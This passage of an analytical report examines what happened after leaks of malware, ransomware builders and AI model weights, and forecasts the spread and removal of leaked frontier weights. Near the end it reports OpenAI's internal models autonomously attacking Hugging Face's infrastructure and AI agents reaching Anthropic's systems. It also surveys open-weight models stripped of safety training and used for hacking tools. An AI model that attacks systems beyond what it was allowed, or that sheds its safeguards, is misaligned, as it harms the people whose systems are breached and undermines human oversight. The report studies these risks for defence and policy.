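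Researchers later found more versions of Mirai. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (2025) cites a comparison of 39 variants, and ThaiCERT's *Hundreds of Mirai Variants Drive 24% Surge in Botnet Activity* (2026) refers to hundreds. The 24% in that title is misleading because it comes from a count of control servers for all botnets, not just Mirai-based ones. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* reports that the same count then fell by 30%, to 14,952, in the first half of 2026.

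In March 2026 the US Justice Department disrupted four botnets whose attacks sometimes reached around 30 terabits per second, according to VPNCentral's *Mirai-based botnets are getting bigger, faster, and more useful to cybercriminals*. That is about 48 times the largest attack Antonakakis and colleagues described. But Mirai's 2016 code may explain little of the increase. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) measured two of Mirai's descendants for eight months and concluded that they had become fundamentally different. As with merged image models, descent from a leak doesn't show how much a descendant still depends on what leaked.

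### Babuk

The Babuk ransomware gang's source code leaked in September 2021, and SecurityWeek's *Leaked Babuk Code Fuels New Wave of VMware ESXi Ransomware* attributes the leak to one of the gang's members. The most valuable part attacked VMware's ESXi, software that lets one physical server run many virtual ones, so encrypting a single ESXi server can stop much of a company's work.

Attackers adopted Babuk's leaked code more slowly than Mirai or EternalBlue. SentinelOne saw few signs of reuse through early 2022, apart from a short-lived "Babuk 2.0" and occasional new Windows ransomware. Trend Micro's *New Linux-Based Ransomware Cheerscrypt Targeting ESXi Devices* describes an early ESXi example from 2022. SentinelOne identified ten ESXi ransomware families derived from Babuk, which emerged between mid-2022 and mid-2023.

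Most of the groups that used Babuk's leaked code were smaller ones, but Conti, then one of the largest gangs, may have used it too. Conti's leaked chat messages from early 2021 show it was struggling to get its own ESXi program to work. A working version appeared in April 2022, seven months after the Babuk leak, and an apparent prototype closely resembles Babuk. SentinelOne suggests that the resemblance could instead be because several gangs hired the same developer. It found no obvious Babuk code in the ESXi programs of four other large gangs, including LockBit.

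The leak may not explain the timing of the increase either. SentinelOne's Alex Delamotte told SC Media that the ESXiArgs campaign had probably shown other criminals how profitable these servers were as targets. If so, that campaign's success motivated the attackers, who then used Babuk's code to carry out their attacks.

Allender and Sirokova (2025) report that a Telegram channel began promoting itself as Babuk Locker in early 2025, four years after the original group shut down. Anyone can adopt the name, so this alone isn't evidence that people were still using the code.

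### The LockBit 3.0 builder

LockBit rents its ransomware to other criminals, known as affiliates, who keep up to 80% of each ransom. On 21 September 2022 one of its developers leaked the builder for version 3.0, according to RH-ISAC's *LockBit 3.0 Builder Code Leak Technical Analysis*. A builder produces finished ransomware from a list of settings, so the user doesn't have to write code.

Kaspersky investigated an attack that used the leaked tool "immediately" after the leak, but gives no exact date. The ransom note came from an unknown group called National Hazard Agency, which stated the ransom amount directly and did not use LockBit's negotiation website. The group's methods resembled those of established gangs, so its members may have been experienced criminals using a new name.

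Kaspersky later examined 396 LockBit 3.0 files, of which 312 (79%) were made with the leaked builders, according to Security Affairs' *Leaked LockBit 3.0 ransomware builder used by multiple threat actors*. Many of the files used the default settings with few changes, which Kaspersky attributed to haste or laziness.

In 77 of the 396 files, the ransom note didn't mention LockBit. That is fairly good evidence that outsiders made those files, since the gang relied on its reputation to get paid. The other 319 are harder to interpret, because an outsider could keep the name to frighten victims, and a LockBit affiliate could use the leaked builder to avoid giving the gang its share. Outsiders may therefore have made anywhere from about a fifth of the files to most of them.

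LockBit accounted for 2.8% of the users attacked by ransomware in early 2026, according to Kaspersky's *IT threat evolution in Q1 2026. Non-mobile statistics*. By the next quarter it had dropped out of the top ten. These figures combine attacks that used the leaked builder with the gang's own attacks, which were still going on, so they don't show how many outsiders were still using the builder.

### Why criminals adopted the tools so quickly

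Companies avoided leaked source code because they feared lawsuits, but that fear does little to deter someone who already faces prison for extortion. Criminals also don't need documentation, a maintenance contract or proof that the seller owns the code.

The rest of the difference comes from complements, the other things people need in order to use what leaked. Unlike the leaked game engines, the attack tools already worked on the machines their users cared about, and those users could get most of what else they needed for free or from other criminals.

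| Tool | Time from leak to first known use | What the user still needed |
|---|---|---|
| EternalBlue | 10 to 14 days | unpatched computers, and a program to install on them |
| Mirai | 19 days at most | a control server, and devices with factory passwords |
| Babuk source code | several months, with most ESXi versions after nine or more | a programmer to adapt it, and access to a victim's network |
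| LockBit 3.0 builder | almost none | access to a victim's network |

Babuk and LockBit make the most informative comparison because both are ransomware and they leaked a year apart. People began using LockBit's builder, which anyone could operate, almost at once, while Babuk's source code for ESXi mostly went unused until people who could adapt it took it up. Two cases can't establish a rule, and LockBit's greater fame may also explain its faster reuse. But Nvidia's certificates, which needed hardly any preparation, also turned up on malware within a day.

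### Did the leaks add harm or did attackers switch tools?

Cisco Talos, a security research group, argues that leaks of ransomware code let unskilled people make their own and lead to more frequent attacks. But a count of attacks with a leaked tool can't establish this, because some of the attackers would otherwise have used another one. The number of attacks that the leak added is

added attacks = N × (1 − s)

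where N is the number of attacks with the leaked tool and s is the share that would have happened anyway. If N is 100, the leak added 80 attacks if s is 0.2, but only 10 if s is 0.9. Malware counts help to estimate N and contain almost nothing about s. An attack that would have happened anyway can also do more damage with a better tool, which the formula leaves out.

For EternalBlue, s was probably low. Criminals had no comparable way to spread through so many Windows computers without anybody clicking on anything. Someone could have worked out the flaw from Microsoft's patch, but that would have taken more skill and time, and more people would have installed the update in the meantime. Buckeye's history provides a rough comparison. Its private use lasted more than a year, and Symantec found attacks on a few organisations in Hong Kong and Belgium from that period. Less than two weeks of public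 availability produced 200,000 infections. Spies prefer to stay unnoticed, so the leak doesn't account for the whole difference, but the difference is too large for switching to explain most of it.

The effect of releasing Mirai's source code is less clear. The biggest attack in the original study hit the journalist Brian Krebs's website nine days before the release. Antonakakis and colleagues estimated that Mirai had infected 200,000 to 300,000 devices that September. The total briefly reached 600,000 after an operator added a way to infect home routers, then fell to about 100,000 the following February. Softpedia reported that Mirai had more than doubled in size by mid-October, which conflicts with these estimates.

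Mirai's operators were largely competing for the same badly protected devices, and their programs deleted one another, so each new botnet added less than its full size to the total. The release mattered more in the long run. Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs* recounts that the three original authors were soon caught and pleaded guilty. Without the release, much of Mirai might have ended with them.

Switching explains much more of the ransomware attacks. An accepted LockBit affiliate already had the program, so the leak mainly let them keep the whole ransom instead of 80%, which is 25% more money for the same attack. The additional attacks would have come mostly from people no gang would accept, or people whose victims were too small to interest a gang.

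Attackers who use a leaked builder seem to account for few of the victims that gangs name in public. Check Point counted 21 new groups in the first quarter of 2026, most of which listed fewer than ten victims each. One established gang, Qilin, listed more victims than the 50 smallest groups combined. These figures miss some attackers with a leaked builder, who often don't run a website for naming victims. When the police break up a gang, its affiliates usually join another. Writing the ransomware was evidently not the hardest part of the business, which also involves breaking into networks, negotiating and laundering the money.

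Kaspersky's *State of ransomware in 2026* (2026) reports that the share of organisations hit by ransomware fell in 2025, even though the leaked code was still available. Leaks therefore don't push attacks up indefinitely, but they could still have added harm, because fewer victims were paying ransoms and attacks might have fallen further without the leaks. A better test would follow the same attackers before and after they got a leaked tool, which few outsiders can do.

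### What limited the damage

Microsoft's patch was the most important defence against EternalBlue, because the tool was useless on any patched computer. WannaCry tried to reach an unregistered web address before spreading, and shut down if it got a response. A researcher registered the address, which stopped many new infections, though Recorded Future reported a version without this check that same weekend. The cryptocurrency miners also helped a little, because they closed the route they had used to get in, which kept WannaCry out.

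Network operators could do something similar for Mirai. Deutsche Telekom updated its customers' routers soon after an attack disconnected 900,000 of them. On one Colombian network, the number of infected devices fell by 98.5% in five months, probably because the operator stepped in.

Defenders also used the leaked code. Babuk's source helped researchers release a free decryption tool about two months after the leak. *LLM-assisted Generation of Pseudo-C2 Servers for IoT Malware Dynamic Analysis* (2026) uses Mirai's source, which is still on GitHub, to check the results of a new malware analysis method. But the LockBit leak made recovery harder for some victims. Kaspersky found that existing decryption tools couldn't recover files encrypted by independent users of the leaked builder, because each user had their own keys.

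Model weights have no equivalent of Microsoft's patch. EternalBlue depended on one flaw and stopped working on any computer where that flaw was fixed, but a capable model could look for other flaws. Defenders could use the same model, or a better one, to find and fix them first, but they would need time and a warning. Microsoft released its patch a month before the public leak, but after Buckeye had begun its attacks. Buckeye also exploited a second flaw, which Microsoft didn't fix until March 2019, three years after the group's first known attack with it.

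Detection would also be much less effective against stolen weights. Antivirus software can recognise LockBit because the program has to run on the victim's computer. Stolen weights stay on the attacker's hardware, so the victim encounters only what the model produces.

Defences aimed at the attack itself would still work. Recorded Future (2026) found that in the first half of 2026 criminals used AI mostly to improve existing malware and intrusion methods, rather than to run whole attacks without people. Software updates, backups and email filters work against such attacks whether or not a model helped write them, although defenders may have to install updates much faster.

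## Withdrawn models, planted passwords and counts of copies

Researchers counted the reuse of EternalBlue, Mirai, Babuk and LockBit after those tools had become famous, so the counts leave out leaked tools that nobody picked up. A better way to estimate how often files spread would be to follow every file in a released set, including the ones nobody copied. Three kinds of evidence come closer to this: models that developers published and then withdrew, passwords that researchers leaked on purpose, and surveys of the main sites for sharing models.

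### Models that developers withdrew

When a developer publishes weights and then deletes the official copy, the result resembles an experiment, because the file was public for a known length of time and anyone can check whether other copies survive.

| Model | Published | Withdrawn | Time online | First known mirror | Copies remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM-2 | 15 April 2024 | the same day or overnight | a few hours | within about a day | yes |
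| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 20 October 2022 | about 29 August 2024 | 22 months | long before the withdrawal | yes |
| VibeVoice-Large | 26 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 9 days | by the day of the withdrawal | yes |

A team at Microsoft Research Asia released **WizardLM-2**, a family of language models, on a Monday, and Microsoft deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. On Tuesday the team apologised for having "accidentally missed" required toxicity testing, according to Android Authority. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* quotes a report that dates the release to Tuesday, probably because the team apologised that day.

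The largest version has 141 billion parameters, or 282 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Copying it takes at least 38 minutes at one gigabit per second, so a few hours were enough. RikudouSage's compressed copy of the smallest version is dated 15 April, probably the day of the release. alpindale's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, a copy of the largest version on Hugging Face, is dated 16 April. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported the following week that several people had uploaded the model again. Some mirrors were copied from other users' uploads, and dreamgen's *WizardLM-2-7B* is marked as one of these duplicates.

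The deletion also made people more curious, much as the demand letters over the AACS disc key had. OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes Reddit users asking eagerly for a model they assumed was toxic. OctoAI asked a testing company to check, though it had an interest in the result because it sold access to open models, including this one. On 9,900 prompts designed to provoke insults, threats and other abuse, WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, where higher means less toxic. The Mistral model from which Microsoft's team had built it scored 89.46. Anyone could already download the Mistral model, so the mirrors probably added little harm of this kind. The test didn't measure whether WizardLM-2 could help with anything more dangerous than abuse.

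**Stable Diffusion 1.5.** The American company Runway released this version of the image model in October 2022 and deleted its Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024 without announcing a reason. Some observers suspected a connection with the December 2023 discovery of child sexual abuse images in the model's training dataset.

By then the model had been public for almost two years and was on many hard drives, so the time to the first mirror means little. The withdrawal mainly broke software that automatically downloaded the model from Runway's address, until someone pointed the software to a copy.

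Download records show how completely the copies replaced the original. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed every download that Hugging Face had recorded since June 2020. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, stable-diffusion-v1-5 accounted for 2.4% of downloads, second only to DeepSeek-R1 with 2.8%, and stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive accounted for 1.1%. The original dates from 2022, so both are almost certainly re-uploads, and together they had more downloads than any new model.

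These percentages probably overstate how many people still wanted the model. Old software keeps downloading old models even when nobody uses them, so Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads in a model's first year. But when someone uploads an old model again, its downloads are counted because the page is new.

**VibeVoice.** Microsoft's VibeVoice turns a script into a conversation between up to four speakers and can imitate a real person's voice from a recording. Sources disagree about when Microsoft withdrew the largest version. AEmotion Studio's *VibeVoice*, a mirror's page, gives 5 September 2025. But PyPI's *VibeVoice*, a backup of the code on the main Python software registry, includes a note from 4 September that Microsoft had deleted the weights and the GitHub project "earlier today". The log in brenth82's *VibeVoice* also dates the backup to 4 September, after the removal.

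The earlier date is right. Microsoft restored the GitHub page without the code on 5 September, and the notice it posted that day probably explains the confusion. In the notice, which is still on its *VibeVoice* page, Microsoft said that people had used the tool in ways that conflicted with its stated purpose. It originally added that the project would stay disabled "until we are confident that out-of-scope use is no longer possible". Microsoft has since dropped that condition and now just reports the removal of the code.

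Whoever made the PyPI backup had saved the code about two days before the deletion, and also reposted the models on Hugging Face. AEmotion Studio's mirror uses weights that a different user uploaded on 4 September. The file is 17.6 gigabytes, which takes under two and a half minutes to download at one gigabit per second. Volunteers have since restored the missing code and converted the model to a more widely supported format, as in Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf*. A compressed version runs in about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

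Microsoft had added an audible disclaimer and a hidden watermark to the model's speech, and it logged requests to look for abuse. AEmotion Studio tells users that all these safeguards are part of the weights and survive in the mirror. That can't be true of the logging, because a copy on a user's own computer can run without contacting Microsoft.

A newer case suggests that people have started to archive models as a precaution. Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image model, on 22 July 2026, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). It later disappeared from Hugging Face, and a user restored it from a copy saved earlier, according to the site's *Mage-Flow* page.

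### What a licence changes

People could legally copy all these models, and deleting the official pages didn't cancel that permission. WizardLM-2 came with the Apache 2.0 licence, which gives everyone an irrevocable right to copy and redistribute the files. VibeVoice and Mage-Flow came with the MIT licence, which also allows copying and redistribution and has no clause for withdrawing permission. Runway's licence banned certain uses of Stable Diffusion 1.5 but granted an irrevocable right to share it.

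The owners of the mirrors could therefore operate openly and confidently on the largest commercial host. Hugging Face's *VibeVoice 7B* page invites any rights holder who reads the licence differently to send a DMCA complaint. Microsoft might have argued that the WizardLM-2 team had no authority to license a model that hadn't passed its safety review, but the copies stayed online.

Copies of a leaked model have no such protection. Meta had LLaMA repositories removed by sending takedown notices, and Miqu stayed on Hugging Face because Mistral tolerated it. An ordinary person would therefore probably find it harder to get a leaked model from a major site a year later than to get a withdrawn one. The withdrawn models are better evidence of how quickly the first copies are made. The people who downloaded WizardLM-2 in its first few hours were trying a new release, and people could copy a leaked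 model just as fast if it attracted as much attention.

These cases still share the bias of other famous leaks, because a withdrawn model that nobody had copied would probably have attracted no articles.

### Planted passwords and keys

Researchers can avoid this bias by leaking something themselves. They know exactly what they leaked, where and when, and can count the leaks that nobody used. Valuable weights would be expensive to use as bait, so the experiments have used passwords and access keys.

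For *What Happens After You Are Pwnd* (2016), Onaolapo, Mariconti and Stringhini set up 100 Gmail accounts and filled them with realistic business email. They leaked 50 of the passwords on public text-sharing sites and 30 on criminal forums, and let password-stealing malware capture the other 20 on test computers. Hidden scripts in the accounts reported when somebody read or sent a message.

Over seven months, strangers got into 90 of the 100 accounts, and the researchers recorded 327 separate accesses. In about two-thirds of these, the visitor logged in and did nothing else that the scripts could detect. Other visitors searched the mail for financial information, sent spam, or changed the password to lock the owner out.

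How fast people used a password depended on where it had leaked. Of the accesses the researchers recorded, 80% came within 25 days of the leak for passwords leaked on text-sharing sites, 60% for those leaked on forums and 40% for those taken by malware. Accesses with the passwords taken by malware came in bursts months apart, which would fit with thieves collecting passwords and selling them in batches. A private theft can therefore do damage months after it happens.

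But private thieves sometimes act quickly. For *Anatomy of a Compromised Account* (2021), the email-security company Agari entered about 8,000 fake logins on phishing sites, where only the criminals running each site would see them. Of the accounts that someone then logged into by hand, half were accessed within 12 hours and 91% within a week. These thieves had set up the phishing sites themselves and were waiting for passwords.

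Access keys for cloud services attract much faster attention, because a program can find and use them without anyone reading a word. Between January and May 2023 the security company Orca placed secret keys for Amazon's cloud in nine kinds of location, and described the results in its *2023 Honeypotting in the Cloud Report*:

| Where Orca left the key | Time until somebody used it |
|---|---|
| GitHub | 2 minutes |
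| Amazon S3, a file storage service | about 8 hours |
| Amazon's registry of software containers | almost 4 months |

Nine kinds of location is a small sample, and another run might give different times, but the gap between two minutes and four months is too wide to be only luck. Attackers watch GitHub constantly because people post keys there every day, and they check places that yield fewer keys much less often.

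Unit 42 described a similar race in October 2023. Its researchers planted Amazon keys in GitHub projects and saw a criminal group use them within five minutes, mostly to mine cryptocurrency. Amazon also scans GitHub and had restricted the keys within about two minutes, so the researchers had to lift the restriction to see what the group would do. The owner can win this race because Amazon checks every use of a key, as Microsoft did with the login tokens that Storm-0558 forged.

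Owners react much more slowly. For *How Bad Can It Git?*, Meli, McNiece and Reaves (2019) searched for passwords and keys that people had posted on GitHub by accident. They could find a new one through GitHub's search a median of 20 seconds after it appeared. After about two weeks, 81% were still there. The researchers didn't try the keys, for ethical reasons, so some of those may already have stopped working.

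GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed secrets, tests whether the secrets it finds still work. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2025* reports that 70% of the valid secrets it found on public GitHub pages in 2022 still worked more than two years later. GitGuardian profits when companies worry about this, and many of the secrets may have protected nothing important. Even so, the owners could have made the leaked secrets useless by revoking them, which often takes a few minutes, and in most cases they hadn't.

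Passwords and keys are a poor guide to how quickly somebody would use leaked weights. A thief can make money from a stolen cloud key within minutes, using computers the victim pays for, whereas using a large model requires hardware, time and a purpose. The experiments are a better guide to how quickly strangers would find the weights. A company that accidentally leaves a valuable file in a popular public place should assume that strangers will find it within minutes, though a file left in an obscure place may go unnoticed for months.

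### Counting modified models

Nobody has surveyed the copies of leaked models across the internet. The closest substitute is a survey of open-weight models from which people have removed the safety training, so the models no longer refuse harmful requests. Most developers would rather these versions didn't exist, and people copy them in the same way and through the same sites as leaked models.

10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, an AI security company's study, searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. The search returned 17,727 candidates. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, sorted them and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. That left 12,360 repositories:

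| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Models with safety training removed ("originals") | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies of such models | 8,164 |
| Merges with other models | 547 |
| Datasets for removing safety training | 178 |

Each original thus had about 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the copies were unevenly spread. One account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, and other people made roughly 1,800 copies of them, or more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two.

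Other surveys give different totals. 10a Labs cites one that covered 8,608 models and another that identified 11,000. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, counting only models tagged as having no guardrails. The surveys used different definitions, so the totals don't show whether the number went up or down.

10a Labs' own count could also be inaccurate. No person checked GPT-5's sorting, and the company didn't estimate how often it was wrong. The survey covers only one model-hosting site and counts repositories, so the same weights can appear several times. It also leaves out the copies on people's computers, which would be the hardest to remove.

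The number of copies is also a poor measure of use. Longpre and colleagues found that 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on Hugging Face accounted for 97.6% of downloads. The other million or so had fewer than 200 downloads each, so many of the 8,164 compressed copies may have hardly any users.

**Applications.** 10a Labs searched GitHub to find out what people did with the models, and found 1,643 applications that used or recommended one. GPT-5 classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. These included tools for hacking, fraud and writing malware, and programs for producing content that only a model without guardrails would provide. The other 75% could serve either lawful or harmful purposes. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37% of all applications.

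The 25% is a share of public software projects, not of users or harm. The applications had about 11,600 stars in total, or seven each on average, which suggests that most were small personal projects. Only nine were dedicated malware generators, though the survey would miss tools that criminals keep private.

Developers published about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025. The increase began in mid-2025 and, according to 10a Labs, coincided with improvements to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs a model with a single command. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the applications, while direct downloads from Hugging Face appear in only 14%. A new tool that made the modified models much easier to produce came after the increase had begun.

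The timing suggests that a convenient way to install models increased use more than thousands of additional models did. It doesn't prove that Ollama caused the growth, because models were also improving and more people were writing software with AI. But the pattern fits LLaMA and LockBit, where use took off once somebody had made the leaked files easy to run.

None of this measures the effect of leaks. 10a Labs studied versions of openly released models, and the people who made those versions could usually point to a licence that allowed changes. A leaked model would probably attract fewer public applications, since few people would want to be publicly linked to one.

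### Does concentration make removal easier?

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies in 10a Labs' survey: mradermacher made 2,905, Triangle104 made 936 and RichardErkhov made 364. The mradermacher account takes requests from the public and produces the files partly automatically. In the wider market, too, people often get models from an intermediary. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models, had 16.4% of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. This was the largest share of any account and well ahead of DeepSeek's.

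The compressed copies seem easier to remove than the originals. Hugging Face could delete 4,205 compressed copies by closing three accounts, whereas the originals came from at least 1,055 accounts. 10a Labs therefore calls the redistributors the narrowest point in the supply.

How much this would achieve depends on how many models have copies from more than one account. Suppose each copy has a 52% chance of belonging to one of the three accounts. If copies of the same model were independent of each other, a model with k copies would lose all of them with probability

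0.52^k

That is 52% for a model with one copy, 27% for a model with two and about 4% for a model with five. Popular models, which have the most copies, would be least affected. The copies aren't independent, though, because one account may post several versions of a model.

Triangle104 is a partial test because the user's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs doesn't say whether the host or the user removed them. It says that copies "continue to persist" elsewhere, but doesn't give a count.

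Removing Triangle104's 936 files lowers the average from 2.35 to 2.08 compressed copies per original model. The published figures allow only a rough estimate of how many models lost their only compressed copy, somewhere between 0 and 936. The upper limit is about 27% of the originals, and most of those originals were presumably still online. Anyone who has an original can compress it again, usually within hours, so a lost copy is much easier to replace than a lost model. A useful follow-up would check whether each of the 936 has a surviving copy and how long a replacement took.

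Closing whole accounts would also remove a lot of lawful material. RichardErkhov has published more than 26,000 models, and the 364 in the survey make up about 1.4% of them. 10a Labs gives 6%, perhaps because it used a smaller total. The host could delete only the offending files, but it would then have to make thousands of decisions about which files those were.

Concentration therefore helps a host make models less convenient, but does much less to make them unavailable. Reducing convenience could still be worthwhile, because 10a Labs' application data suggest that most developers respond to it. The benefit would last until another account took over mradermacher's work. The methods are simple enough to copy, though few people may want to handle thousands of requests for free.

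### How model hosts decide

A page on Hugging Face can disappear because its owner deletes it, the site accepts a copyright complaint, or the site enforces its own rules. Owners can delete their own pages immediately, as Microsoft and Runway did, but need one of the other two methods to remove anyone else's copy. Copyright complaints, which NovelAI and Meta used against copies of their models, are of little use to a developer that has already licensed everyone to make copies.

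The host's own rules began as improvisation. *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes a case from the summer of 2022, when the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open-weight model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's most notorious board. He used the model to run a bot that posted there more than 30,000 times, and he uploaded the model, GPT-4chan, to Hugging Face.

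Hugging Face had no policy for such a case. Three days later Clément Delangue, its chief executive, called the experiment inappropriate but offered to keep the model online if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that let visitors try it in a browser. This would have kept the file available to researchers while making it harder for casual visitors to use, but the staff eventually blocked access altogether. Hosts can also require people to request access, as Meta did with LLaMA, but this works only while nobody else posts an unrestricted copy.

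Gorwa and Veale explain why models are harder to judge than pictures or posts. A moderator can compare a picture with the rules, but a model is also a tool, and the same file may serve both a researcher studying hate speech and someone who wants to produce it. One user objected to the GPT-4chan decision on these grounds. Gorwa and Veale found that model hosts at the time fell between the main laws on platforms and on AI, so they largely set their own rules.

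Hugging Face now has a content policy but seems to enforce it case by case. In November 2026 Stokel-Walker reported that the site had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks and was still hosting thousands without guardrails. The marketing probably made the removal easier to decide on because it showed what the model was for. If the site deleted every model with "uncensored" in its tags, uploaders could stop using the word, which would make the models harder for both users and moderators to find.

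## What the record predicts for the weights of stronger models

Since Miqu leaked in January 2024, nobody seems to have publicly reported a theft or leak of weights that a leading AI company meant to keep secret. Forecasts about the weights of the strongest models therefore have to rest on leaks of weaker models and other kinds of files.

The quiet period is only weak evidence that such leaks are rare. If public leaks happened at random about once a year, the chance of none in 34 months would be e^(−34/12), or 6%. If they happened once every three years, the chance would be 39%. Private thefts could have been more frequent without the public knowing.

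### Recent intrusions at AI companies

In October 2026, AI agents run by a security startup called Cathedral found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in less than 12 hours, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software.

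AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) lists what was within reach: meeting notes, details of pay and job offers, and workplace chat messages. Anthropic said it had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and had closed the access that day. It also said the agents hadn't reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

That is the company's own account. But Cathedral had a strong incentive to advertise anything more valuable it had taken, and it seems to have described only business systems. The messages could still help a later thief work out which employees have access to the weights.

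Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* that Hugging Face detected an autonomous attack on its infrastructure in July, and that OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models had carried it out. Most weights on Hugging Face are free to download, so a break-in there threatens frontier weights much less than a break-in at a developer.

### Forecasts for a public leak

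Suppose somebody posts a working link to the complete, unencrypted weights of a leading company's newest public model, hosted on a server with a fast connection. Suppose also that the model has a trillion parameters. The leading closed developers don't publish their models' sizes, so the true figure could be several times larger or smaller.

The percentages below are judgements from a few dozen cases, most of them famous.

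| Forecast | Probability | What would show it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody outside the company has a complete copy within 24 hours | 90% | the link works for a day, and no complete copy turns up in the next month |
| Large American hosts remove most openly labelled copies within two weeks of a notice | 85% | most are still online after two weeks |
| A member of the public with a fast connection can still download the weights a year later | 90% | repeated searches of torrents and foreign hosts find no complete copy |
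| Outsiders publish convincing output from the model within a week | 80% | nobody does |
| A government or security company ties a real attack to the model within six months | 60% | no such report appears |
| A free, lawfully released model equals it on public benchmarks within nine months | 85% | the leaked model is still clearly ahead |

One miss wouldn't refute a 90% forecast, but several misses in the same leak would suggest that LLaMA, Miqu and the other past cases are a poor guide to leaks of frontier weights.

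### How soon copies would be out of reach

A terabyte takes 2 hours 13 minutes to copy at one gigabit per second, and about 13 minutes on a rented server that is ten times faster. Meta needed about two hours to shut off the private link to LLaMA. A company that reacted as quickly could stop many people from finishing a download of a frontier model, but probably not those with the fastest connections.

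A very large file would give the company more time. At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 is 5.6 terabytes, which takes more than 12 hours to transfer at one gigabit per second and 75 minutes at ten.

The company would have the best chance of stopping a leak if the leaker had a slow connection. Someone uploading at 50 megabits per second needs 44 hours to send out a complete terabyte, even over BitTorrent, because downloaders can only pass on pieces that the source has already sent. If police or an internet provider disconnected that person on the first day, the downloaders would be left with fragments.

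### How likely is complete removal?

Suppose n copies exist and the owner gets each one removed with probability r. If the removals are independent, the chance that every copy disappears is

r^n

If the owner removes each of n = 100 copies independently with probability r = 0.95, the chance of removing all of them is about 0.6%, and on average five copies survive. At r = 0.99, the chance of removing all 100 is still only 37%.

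In practice, one host may decide about many copies at once, so their removals aren't independent. If the hundred copies were on five sites, and each site had a 95% chance of deleting everything it held, the chance of complete removal would be 0.95^5, or 77%. GitHub does roughly this when it disables a whole fork network, and a few accounts make most of the compressed copies on Hugging Face.

The formula also assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove, which isn't true. The chance of removing them all can't be higher than the chance of removing the hardest one to remove. For a copy on a disk in somebody's drawer, r is close to zero, so one such copy makes complete removal almost impossible whatever the hosts do.

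Then there are new uploads. If each surviving public copy leads to m new ones before the next round of notices, the number of public copies changes in each round by a factor of

(1 − r)(1 + m)

At r = 0.95, public copies multiply only if each surviving copy leads to more than 19 new ones. Reposts of the 16-byte AACS key grew at that rate for a few days. That growth is much harder to achieve with a terabyte of weights, especially after public attention fades. Persistent takedown notices could therefore make the weights hard to find on ordinary sites, though anyone who knew where to look could still get them.

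Removal might also work better than it did for LLaMA. A government could treat frontier weights as a matter of national security, so that people who shared them risked prison rather than a copyright complaint. That would discourage many of the hobbyists who kept Miqu online. But it would do little to stop people in countries that refused to cooperate, and the weights would probably survive if even a few of them kept sharing copies.

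### The cost of running a trillion parameters

To run a model at a useful speed, a user needs enough fast memory for all its weights. A trillion parameters take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's H200 processor has 141 gigabytes of memory (gpu-cost.pages.dev, *NVIDIA H200 rental price per hour*, 2026), and the newer B200 has 192 (gpu-cost.pages.dev, *NVIDIA B200 rental price per hour*, 2026). Median rental prices for November 2026 were $4.61 an hour for an H200 and $7.99 for a B200, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026).

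| Size of the weights | H200s needed | Price per hour | B200s needed | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 gigabytes (8 bits) | 8 | $36.88 | 6 | $47.94 |
| 500 gigabytes (4 bits) | 4 | $18.44 | 3 | $23.97 |

These counts leave between 64 and 152 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. Running the model continuously on H200s for a month would cost about $26,600 at 8 bits and $13,300 at 4 bits. The actual cost could be quite different. Sarı found H200s listed at $2.09 to $13.78 an hour, and many providers rent chips only in servers of eight.

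Finding the chips may be harder than paying for them. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes a shortage of processors to rent in early 2026. In early November, Sarı could confirm stock for only 15% of B200 listings, though some of the others may also have had chips to rent.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in late 2026, is the nearest observable guide to who could run a leaked frontier model. Anyone can download all 2.8 trillion parameters from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page. The Chinese technology site IT之家 puts the weights at about 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits and considers it practically impossible to run them on a single machine with consumer graphics cards (问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Two servers with eight H200s each would hold the weights and cost about $74 an hour. Martindale (2026), in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI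 industry*, wrote that the previous version also needed serious hardware to run at scale.

A patient person could manage with less. For each token, Kimi K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its parameters, or 52 gigabytes at 4 bits. Reading them from memory sets a limit for a single user:

tokens per second ≤ memory speed / bytes read per token

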